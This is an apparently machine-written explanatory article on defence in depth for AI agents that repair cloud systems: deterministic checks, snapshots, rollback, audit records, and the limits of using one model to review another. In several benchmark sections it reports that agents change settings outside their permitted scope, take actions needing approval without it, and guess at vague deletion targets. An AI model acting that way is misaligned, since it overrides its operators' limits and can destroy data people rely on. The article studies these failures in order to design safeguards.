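# Defence in depth for AI-assisted operations: deterministic checks, audit logs, snapshots and rollback

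## Automated repair and the safeguards placed around it

Automated remediation is the repair of a running computer system by software instead of by hand. It is mostly applied to cloud services, such as online shops and payment systems, which consist of many programs that run on shared machines in a data centre and call one another over a network. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a fault (a condition that can produce wrong behaviour), a failure (a departure of the service from its specification) and an incident (a period in which the service misses an operating target or credibly threatens to). In the survey's example, a new release of a payment service never clears its cache. Memory fills up, payment calls slow down, the checkout program retries them, and the retries add traffic until customers abandon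 their orders. Restarting the payment service may reduce the delay for a while, but the fault remains. Going back to the previous release removes the fault, but recovery is complete only when the backed-up queues have returned to normal.

Engineers first repaired faults by hand, and in many places still do. An alert wakes the on-call engineer, who follows a runbook, a written procedure for a known kind of fault. Teams then turned the most common runbook steps into scripts, such as restarting a process that has stopped responding or deleting old log files when disk usage passes a set level. Scripts are predictable but little help with faults their authors did not foresee. Zhao and colleagues judge fixed rules and manual scripts insufficient for many investigations in services whose dependencies keep changing. Statistical tools, known as AIOps, helped engineers detect and locate such faults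 from logs and measurements. The latest development is the agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can read an unfamiliar log, guess at a cause, run a query to test the guess and then send a command that changes the system.

Much of the research on such agents uses Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs in packaged units called pods and spreads them across many machines. Engineers declare the state they want, such as five copies of a web server, and Kubernetes repeatedly compares this state with what is running and corrects any difference.

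*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes five levels that Google uses to grade the handover of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large services running, from people to software. At L0 people do everything. At L1 software investigates, and a person decides and acts. At L2 the software also acts, once a person has approved the plan. At L3 it acts without approval in bounded, well-defined cases, and at L4 it works through a whole incident, trying a second repair if the first one fails. Google's own repair agent, AI Operator, runs at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations. Few published systems go that far. Of 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 gave advice, six could read but not change anything, and two could make changes. Neither of those two came with a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

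### Why a repair differs from a diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis wastes time, but a wrong repair changes the system and can do more damage than the original fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that this risk is greater with agents than with people because agents act faster, so a bad action can spread across more services before anyone notices. The services and data that an action can damage if it goes wrong are called its blast radius.

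Language models diagnose failures well, but they often choose an invalid repair even when the diagnosis is right. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 302 incidents, produced by injecting faults into a demonstration web shop on Kubernetes. For each incident, they listed the valid repairs and some invalid ones. The strongest language-model methods named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, the methods that propose repairs picked an invalid one 39.5% to 62.0% of the time.

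In these mistakes, the method correctly identifies which service is in trouble but gets wrong what should change and where. For example, when a program cannot reach another because the lookup of the other's network address is broken, the method proposes restarting the program. When a faulty traffic rule sends requests to the wrong place, it again proposes a restart, although the repair is to withdraw the rule. An incorrect restart is fairly harmless, but the same mistake with a delete command is not.

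### How often agents succeed

Early success rates were very low. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reported in February 2025 that agents resolved 13.8% of site-reliability scenarios. The version that Jha and colleagues published that July used a larger set of scenarios and reported 11.4%. Both figures are for models from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents, using early-2026 models, on 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems. Between 40.4% and 78.5% of repairs succeeded, depending on the agent, the model and whether the test included unrelated background disturbances. At best, an agent both diagnosed the problem correctly and repaired it in 60.7% of runs. But most of the 90 problems resemble those in older benchmarks. On the 13 with new kinds of failure, such as disk errors or overloads that sustain themselves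 after their trigger has gone, the strongest agent's combined rate for diagnosis and repair fell from 60.8% to 28.2% in runs without disturbances, and the other two agents with strong models ended below 20%.

SREGym also reports less discouraging results on the link between diagnosis and repair than the web-shop study does. After a correct diagnosis, 68% to 89% of repairs succeeded. After a wrong one, 22% to 62% still did, partly because the agents could see that the failure persisted and try something else. These retries raise the success rate but also add risk, since each one is another change to a live system, based on a diagnosis that may be wrong.

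The newest study, *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models in 3,000 trials on 20 repair tasks in live applications. To pass its stricter test, the service must recover under continuing traffic, the repair must last, and the agent must not have changed anything outside its permitted scope. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all reasoning settings, Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 54%, and the two weakest models, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3, 26% each. More reasoning hardly helped, since the pass rate across the eight models with five settings rose from 39.2% at the lowest to 43.8% at the highest, well within the margin of error.

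In 448 of the failed trials, the agent changed a setting it was not permitted to change, and in 261 of those the setting belonged to a different subsystem from the fault. Agents carried out every action of the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but only 59% of those trials passed. Some agents stopped before the service had recovered. Others spoiled a correct repair by making further changes, such as raising a connection pool past its ceiling after they had fixed it.

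The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only 20 tasks, 13 of them on one application that the team built for the purpose. No human engineers took part. For comparison, Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live PostgreSQL databases in which human administrators repaired 93.4% of scenarios safely and the best automated system 17.9%. Google's AI Operator has perhaps had the most practice on real incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has run on thousands of them, but don't give the share that it repaired. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and computer operations, finds the same imbalance across the literature, with fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose and much less for agents that change things.

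### The sequence of steps

An agent that fails on a third of its repairs may still be worth using if those failures do little harm. The safeguards are meant to limit that harm, on the theory that one will catch what another misses.

1. Propose: the agent names an action, the exact resource that it would change and its evidence, and changes nothing yet.
2. Check: ordinary code tests the proposal against fixed rules, with no model judgement in it, so that the same input always gets the same verdict (a deterministic check).
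3. Claim: the worker, meaning the process that will carry out the repair, makes an entry in a shared store that only one worker can make, and so takes the sole right to act.
4. Re-validate: immediately before acting, the worker checks again that the facts which justified the action still hold.
5. Snapshot: the worker copies the present state of the resource, so as to be able to restore it.
6. Act: the worker makes the change.
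7. Verify: a test establishes whether the fault is gone and nothing else has broken.
8. Keep or roll back: if the test passes, the change stays; if it fails, the worker returns the resource to its recorded earlier state (rollback) or, where an effect cannot be reversed, offsets it with a new action such as a refund (compensation).

Throughout, the system writes audit records: durable entries stating what was proposed, permitted, done and observed, and by whom.

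Google's AI Operator cannot run commands on production systems itself. It sends a request to a separate control program, which predicts what the action would do (a dry run), confirms that the action belongs to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. If the risk looks high, the control program sends the request to a person for approval. After the action, it polls the system to see whether the repair worked. Google stores a trace of every run, and engineers can halt all agents at once with a "red button". The published description does not include a snapshot step.

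In 2003, before current AI agents existed, the computer scientists Aaron Brown and David Patterson proposed an undo facility for human operators, who also make mistakes under pressure. Stratus, one of the three agents in SREGym, has a version of this facility that undoes a failed repair and tries again. Clark and colleagues credit this mechanism for Stratus's 78.5% repair rate, the highest in their study. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Claude Code with the same model reached 75.6%, and once the testers added background disturbances, Stratus fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed about the same, at 76.3%.

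### A running example: the full disk

Suppose a disk in a Kubernetes cluster is 96% full. If it fills up, the databases that write to it will stop accepting data. An agent receives the alert and lists the disk's volumes, which are portions of storage that a pod can attach and use as its own drive. One large volume looks unused because no running pod is attached to it, so the agent proposes deleting it. But a billing job attaches this volume on the last night of every month, and the volume holds the only copy of that month's usage figures.

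The proposal to delete the volume could be wrong in two ways. A list of attached volumes covers only what is running at that moment, so being unattached is weak evidence that a volume is unused. The agent may also have misread why the disk is full. If a broken program is writing error messages in a loop, the disk will fill again a few hours after the volume is deleted.

A deterministic check could stop the deletion, but only if someone wrote the right rule. A rule against deleting volumes attached to a pod would allow it, because that rule relies on the same weak evidence as the agent. A rule against deleting protected volumes would stop it if someone had marked the volume as protected.

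The agent next claims the alert, because another agent may have received the same one. If both act, the second will find the first volume gone and move on to the next one that looks unused. A claim prevents this unless the agent holding it stalls. If the claim then expires and another agent takes over, the first may resume work as if it still held the claim.

Re-validation deals with facts that have gone out of date. In SREGym, the agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change, so an early observation can be minutes old by the time the agent acts on it. On the last night of the month, the billing job might attach the volume during that interval. A second check would catch this, unless the job starts in the instant between the check and the deletion. On any other night, the second check finds the volume still unattached, and the deletion goes ahead.

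Saving the snapshot to a disk with 4% of its space left could cause the outage that the repair was meant to prevent. Some storage systems also delete a volume's snapshots when the volume is deleted. A snapshot taken while the billing job is writing may contain incomplete figures.

Even the deletion, a single command, can go wrong. If two volumes have similar names, the worker may delete the wrong one. The network may also drop the reply, so that the worker cannot tell whether the volume is gone or whether to send the command again.

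The disk then falls to 60% full, the alert clears and every service answers, so the change passes verification and the system keeps it. The billing job, the only program that needed the volume, will not run for another two weeks, so a test made now would not reveal the problem.

Many teams delete old snapshots after a week or so to save space, so rollback may no longer be possible by the end of the month. If the snapshot still exists, the disk may not have room for the large volume it would restore. If the billing job has already sent out invoices based on incomplete figures, restoring the volume will not recall them, and the company has to issue corrections.

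An engineer investigating what happened will start with the audit records. If the system kept them on the full disk, that night's entries may be missing because writes were failing. If the entries survive but contain only the agent's own description, "deleted unused volume", the engineer won't learn from them which volume it was or why the agent treated it as unused.

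## The argument for layers, and what independence requires

Each safeguard in the full-disk example could let the deletion through, but not always for the same reason. Engineers call this use of several safeguards defence in depth.

The approach took shape in the nuclear industry. Early designers placed several physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that the barriers themselves also needed protection. Designers therefore added levels of protection, at first three: generous design margins, control systems that correct abnormal operation, and safety equipment that keeps an incident from becoming a severe accident. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the industry paid more attention to limiting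 severe damage inside the plant and to protecting the public once radioactive material had escaped, and the number of levels grew to five. IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) applies the scheme to small modular reactors.

Each level acts when the one before it fails. The IAEA puts prevention first because a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state. The same is true of computer systems, where a rollback has to work on a system that the bad change has already disturbed. The aim is that a failure at one level, or even a combination of failures at several, should not spread to later levels, which requires the levels to be independent of one another.

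James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, published the best-known picture of the idea in 1990. In his Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. The holes keep changing in size and position, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up for a moment. Some holes are mistakes made on the spot, such as a pilot's error. Others lie dormant for months, such as a hospital's habit of storing two drugs in similar packaging side by side. In the disk example, the agent made a mistake on the spot when it misread the volume list, while the volume may have lacked its "protected" mark for years.

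Critics have complained that people apply the Swiss cheese model too broadly and with too little else to support it. For automated repair, the problem is its assumption that the holes in each slice are randomly placed. If the holes in one slice tend to line up with those in the next, extra slices help much less than the model suggests.

### The argument in four steps

Applied to an agent's repairs, the argument runs as follows.

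1. Every check sometimes fails to stop a bad action.
2. The checks fail on different occasions.
3. A bad action does harm only if all the checks fail.
4. So harm is rare.

The layers' miss rates can be multiplied only if "on different occasions" means that the checks are statistically independent. Checks are independent when knowing that one has missed a bad action does not change the odds that another will miss it too. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of bad actions together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

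Every check sometimes fails, but it is hard to measure how often, especially for all the layers together. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 bad actions get through, a team would have to try about 3,000 of them and see none succeed. Measuring a 10% miss rate for each layer takes only a few hundred trials, but the team can multiply those rates to estimate the combined rate only if the layers are independent, which the smaller trials do not test.

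In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA similarly argue that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates needed when lives depend on the software. They also argue that the other arguments for independence are too weak to let engineers take it as an axiom. An online shop can tolerate much higher failure rates than an aircraft, so its engineers have a better chance of running the full test. If they skip it, they have no better grounds than aircraft designers for assuming independence.

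### What makes a check load-bearing

The claim that safety does not depend on any single check needs a testable definition. Safety engineers have one in the fault tree, a diagram with the harm at the top and the failures that could produce it below. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures when any one is enough. Engineers use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the harm.

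A check is load-bearing if, once the agent has proposed a bad action, that check's failure alone is enough to cause the harm. If a single rule is all that prevents the agent from deleting the billing volume, and nobody has a copy of the data, that rule is load-bearing. If the team adds a snapshot and a reliable way to restore it in time, the data is lost only if both the rule and the recovery fail, so neither is load-bearing.

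Whether a layer offers protection depends on the harm. A snapshot protects against losing the usage figures but not against wrong invoices, and the rule may still be the only protection against those.

It also depends on how much the tree includes. Suppose the rule and the re-validation both consult the list of attached volumes. If the tree shows them only as two separate checks, neither is load-bearing. But an error in the list defeats both, so the list belongs in the tree too, where it forms a cut set by itself. A team could truthfully report that none of its checks was load-bearing and still have a single point of failure.

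Nuclear engineers admit that independent levels of defence may not always be feasible. The IAEA gives the example of a reactor's pressure vessel bursting suddenly. Engineers instead guard against this through the choice of materials for the vessel, regular inspection and extra design margins.

The strict definition doesn't cover a common situation, in which safety depends mostly on one layer. Risk analysts therefore also calculate how much the risk multiplies when a given layer is absent. With three independent layers that each miss 10%, removing any one raises the share of bad actions that get through from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a factor of ten. Suppose instead that one layer misses only 1% and the other two each miss half. Together they let through 1 in 400. Removing a weak layer doubles the risk, but removing the strong one multiplies it by a hundred, to 1 in 4. No check is load-bearing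 in the strict sense, because no single failure causes the harm, but in practice safety depends on the strong layer. Teams can measure this on a test system by switching off one layer at a time and counting the bad actions that get through.

### Failures with a common cause

Layers can fail together because of something that they share. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this, the beta-factor model:

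P = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Here P is the share of bad actions that get past all the layers, n is the number of layers, q is the share that each layer misses, and β is the fraction of those misses that come from a cause shared by all the layers. The first term covers cases where the shared cause makes every layer miss at once. The second covers cases where every layer misses, each for its own reasons.

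If three layers each have a 10% miss rate, and a tenth of those misses have a common cause that affects all three, the probability that every layer misses is P = 0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)³ = 0.01 + 0.0007, or about 1 in 93. Without the common cause, it would be 1 in 1,000. The table gives results for other cases, all with layers that have a 10% miss rate.

| Layers | No common cause | 1% of misses shared | 10% shared | 50% shared |
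| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 19 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 991 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

If a tenth of misses are shared, going from three layers to five lowers the overall miss rate only from 1 in 93 to 1 in 100, and adding more layers cannot improve on that. Keeping three layers and cutting the shared fraction, β, from 10% to 1% lowers it to 1 in 508. A team in this position should therefore look for what its layers have in common before it adds another. These values of β are illustrative, and the formula is crude, since a real cause may disable two layers out of three.

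The IAEA names fire, flooding and earthquakes as hazards that can both start an accident and disable the equipment meant to handle it. Designers guard against fire by dividing the plant into fire zones and keeping redundant safety lines physically apart. The full disk is a similar hazard, because it is the fault that needs repair and also leaves no room for the snapshot or the audit records. Permissions can create the same problem. If the agent's credentials let it delete both a volume and its snapshots, one bad command can remove both the data and the means of recovering it, which is roughly what happened in the PocketOS deletion.

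According to a set of IAEA slides, redundant parts of the same level also need to be independent of each other. Two copies of a snapshot on one disk are lost together if the disk fails, however well the team has separated them from the rules that check the agent's proposals.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any flaw, because some bad actions are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all bad actions are easy to spot and half are hard, and each of three layers misses 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. The average miss rate is still 10%, but about 1 in 290 bad actions now gets through instead of 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of those are hard ones. This happens even if the layers fail independently on each action. A deletion that looks like routine cleaning is probably hard for a rule, a second model and a human approver to catch.

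### Layers in parallel and links in series

The third step of the argument, that harm requires every check to fail, holds only for safeguards in parallel, where any one is enough to prevent the harm. Some safeguards are in series, so the protection fails if any one of them fails.

Recovering from a bad change requires three steps to succeed: the worker takes a usable snapshot beforehand, verification detects the problem, and the restore works. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. Snapshot, verification and rollback therefore make up one layer, which fails to reverse about 14% of bad changes.

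Counting links as layers makes lasting harm look much rarer than it is. Suppose a rule that misses 10% of bad actions is placed in front of this recovery process. Someone who counts four layers, with miss rates of 10%, 5%, 5% and 5%, will calculate that 1 bad action in 80,000 does lasting harm. The correct figure, still assuming independence, is about 1 in 70, because recovery fails if any of its three links fails.

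Nuclear sites have the same problem. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* observes that the multiple barriers around a site are not independent layers, because each helps detect or delay an intruder, and both detection and delay need a response. Without guards to respond, a fence and an alarm do little to stop an intruder.

The seven mechanisms around an agent's repair are therefore not seven layers. Take the harm of deleting data that somebody needs:

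- The fixed rules are a layer, since they can stop the deletion by themselves.
- Re-validation is a layer only when the facts have changed since the agent looked. If the agent misread them in the first place, re-validation may just confirm the mistake.
- Snapshot, verification and rollback are one layer between them.
- The claim protects against a different harm, two workers repairing the same fault.
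- The audit record stops nothing while the repair is running, although engineers can use it afterwards to find out which layers failed.

That leaves three layers at most. In the disk example, on most nights, re-validation finds nothing new and verification runs too early to trigger a rollback. On those nights, only the fixed rules remain of the system's seven safeguards, and they work only if someone has marked the volume as protected.

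### Programs written separately

The assumption that separate safeguards fail independently comes from hardware, where two pumps wear out at different times and a spare improves reliability a great deal. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that the same conclusion does not follow directly for software, which fails because of design mistakes. Two programs written from the same requirements may contain the same mistake.

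Computer scientists had proposed protecting critical software by N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The standard test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

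Six of the programs never failed, and all the others were right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line and forgot one of the two ways in which they can. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the line mistake to a poor understanding of geometry. They did not blame the written requirements, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up. They left open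 why so many faults were shared, but one of their hypotheses was that some parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different programmers into the same errors. Coming from different universities made no visible difference, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. They also said the result showed N-version programming to be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

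Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and across several tools.

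Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. This is the best evidence that redundancy is worth having even when failures are correlated, but it needs careful reading. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and a vote easily suppresses one bad program. At the 95th percentile, single programs failed 429 times and groups of three failed 419 times, so voting made almost no difference there. In the formula, voting shrank the second term and left the shared failures in place.

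These results matter for automated repair because agents now write code for checks as well as for products. If the same model writes a rule and later proposes the action it should stop, the same misunderstanding may affect both. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of using several programs, on 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

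### One language model checking another

A second language model can review what the agent proposes before the worker carries it out. This review adds less protection the more often the two models make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would also have given.

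The same pattern shows up in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have that correlation, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. Both are wrong on roughly 1 question in 21, compared with 1 in 156 if their errors were independent.

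Choosing top models from different companies did not help in this experiment, since their errors were about as correlated as those of top models from one company. Mixing strong and weak models did lower the correlation, which was only 0.07 between one of the strong models and a small open-weight one (a model that anyone can download and run). But Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed panel of eleven judges was slightly less accurate by majority vote than the three strong models alone, 91.5% against 93.3%, because the weak judges made many errors, even though they were different ones.

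In a layered system, one objection is enough to stop an action, so weak reviewers cannot outvote a strong one as they could under majority voting. A weak reviewer can still raise false alarms, and if it objects to every third repair, people will learn to ignore it.

A common measure of the loss is the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, that number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. With φ at 0.39, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.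 When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost certainly be right. Human annotators often disagree on such sentences, so a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

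*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the experiment closest to reviewing an agent's work. It used 30 programs and documents, probably all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The records are also somewhat unreliable, since Song had to discard one run of uncertain origin and has no raw outputs for the other same-model reviews.

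So a different model probably adds something, but much less than a full independent layer. None of these experiments involved repairs to running systems, so the size of the benefit there is a guess. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an external statement of what the code is for, no second model has a basis for noticing a requirement that nobody wrote down, although it can compare code with code. In the disk example, a second model that sees the same list of attached volumes may well agree that the billing volume is unused. A record that the billing job needs the volume would help more than a second model's review.

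### Complexity and complacency

Some scholars of accidents doubt that adding safeguards makes systems safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Safety devices are also parts, so they add interactions. One of his cases is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966 after a piece of metal installed as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant. Knight and Leveson also mention in a footnote that redundancy can make hardware less reliable, because there are more components to fail.

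The safeguards in automated repair can themselves cause failures. A worker that stalls while holding a claim can block an urgent repair. A false alarm in verification can trigger a rollback that undoes a good repair, and a snapshot can fill the disk.

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In later work on redundancy, he argued that people may take less care when they know others are also on guard, and that organisations may run greater risks when they feel protected. For example, an engineer who knows that a repair can be rolled back may approve it after a glance. Some advocates of N-version programming had already reasoned this way. According to Knight and Leveson, they argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because the vote would make up for it, and one proposal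 was to buy the software by mail order from hobbyists.

A team can compare the size of these effects with the benefit of the new layer. Suppose the layer stops 90% of the bad actions that reach it, but people relax so much that twice as many reach it. Harm still falls to a fifth of what it was. If the layer stops only half, the same carelessness cancels the whole gain, and any trouble the layer itself causes leaves the team worse off than before. So the objection is much stronger against weak layers than against good ones.

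A team can also look for signs of complacency by counting the bad actions that earlier layers miss and a later layer catches, and checking whether they are becoming more frequent. The IAEA addresses complacency with a rule that having several elements of defence does not justify continued operation when one is missing. For repairs, this would mean that an agent whose snapshot system is down must stop making changes that need a snapshot, however well the other checks are working.

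Perrow's objection applies more strongly to some safeguards than to others. A rule that blocks an action can delay a repair and so prolong an outage, but it changes nothing in the system. A rollback changes a live system automatically, often in a hurry, and can destroy valid data written since the snapshot, so it needs checks of its own.

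## Deterministic checks on a proposed action

A rule can block a bad repair only if the agent's commands have to pass through it. Suppose a team wants to stop agents from ever deleting a protected volume. It can put that rule in the agent's prompt, the instructions the language model receives with every task. It can have a second model review each proposed command and flag the bad ones. Or it can write a few lines of code that look up the volume's label and reject the command if the label is "protected". Only the code is a deterministic check. It runs in the program that performs deletions, so it applies even when the agent wrongly treats the volume as safe to delete.

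### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

Instructions in a prompt prevent some bad actions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky runs. The test was hard because the agents lacked some of the facts they needed to apply the rules.

The same instruction can also affect two models differently. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked two models to propose responses to 200 closed incidents from a financial organisation's security team, choosing from five actions. Isolating or restoring a machine required approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules much more often when the prompt included the policy text, while GPT-5.2 broke them slightly less often. A deterministic program then removed 466 unapproved actions from the plans without reducing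 how many of the human analysts' steps they contained.

The figure of 466 shows how often the models proposed such actions. It is weak evidence about the program's quality, because the program removes every unapproved action by design and only two of its four rules ever applied to these incidents. Barbieri and colleagues also considered using a second model as the judge, but decided against it because its verdicts could vary from run to run, which would make them hard to audit.

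In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured how much deterministic checks add to a written policy in a simulated airline help desk. The agent is given the policy, but the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, including forbidden ones. With the policy alone, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, completed 29.6% of 250 trials. In 78% of the observed failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. The team then added four checks, each of which reads the proposed request and the current booking record, then allows the request or rejects it with a reason. Success rose to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with 750 new trials per condition.

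Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but in a single small run. The team also did not try a more forceful prompt. The agent could read the reason for each rejection, so some of the improvement may come from that extra information.

The difference between code and instructions was clear in a task where a customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several models and settings, the agent with the checks handled this correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, while no version without them succeeded more than once. The check used the booking record rather than the customer's story. Similarly, in a repair, a misleading comment such as "old volume, safe to delete" could fool both an agent and a second model, but it would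 not affect a rule that reads only the volume's label.

Extra checks are of little use where the tools already enforce the policy. In a retail version of the same test, the tools already returned an error for forbidden requests, and adding checks slightly lowered success, though the change was within the margin of error. Reddy and colleagues traced most of the drop to a bug in one of their own checks, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

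### What agents do with vague instructions

Many operations requests, such as "clean up the old one", leave the agent to work out the target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle them. The study used 69 routine tasks, such as deleting stale branches or restarting a deployment, with 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether they placed the work on a contained system or a shared one. The correct action was the same in every version of a task. Five combinations of coding tool and model ran every version, with no person confirming their commands.

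When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. The abstract mistakenly gives this range as a share of all runs, and Fu and colleagues repeat the error in their Incident-Arena paper. The correct range for all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often asked a question or stopped without acting.

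The biggest problem was an unclear target. When the instruction named the target in full, 67.9% of the actions were safe, compared with only 8.6% for the vaguest wording. The agents could have asked which object the user meant, but they often picked a plausible one and went ahead. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%.

The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread. A team therefore can't assume that an agent will be more careful when an error would do more damage, and has to enforce that caution in code.

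These models were small or are no longer recent, and Ji and colleagues replaced heavier tools such as Kubernetes with imitations. The rates for the best current models may be lower, but the newer models in Incident-Arena also acted outside their permitted scope.

Repairs may also be riskier than the average task in this study. When a task concerned a single object, such as a branch or a build folder, agents went beyond the permitted scope in 14% to 38% of runs. The figure was 60% for deployment and traffic control, and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring. Changes there go through shared settings that affect other services. The 77% is rough because the paper gives the number of tasks behind it as seven in one place and three in another.

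### The main forms of check

The simplest check is to withhold permission. In Kubernetes, each account has a list of the operations it may perform on each kind of object, and the cluster refuses everything else. An agent whose account lacks permission to delete volumes cannot delete one, even if it misreads the situation.

Credentials are usually too coarse to be the only check. The agents in Incident-Arena overstepped even though they had limited accounts with no general access to the cluster. In 70 failed trials, the agent changed a neighbouring setting in the right subsystem, and in 57 it changed the right setting but set it beyond the allowed value. Account permissions normally cover whole objects, so an agent allowed to edit a connection pool can also set it to a harmful size.

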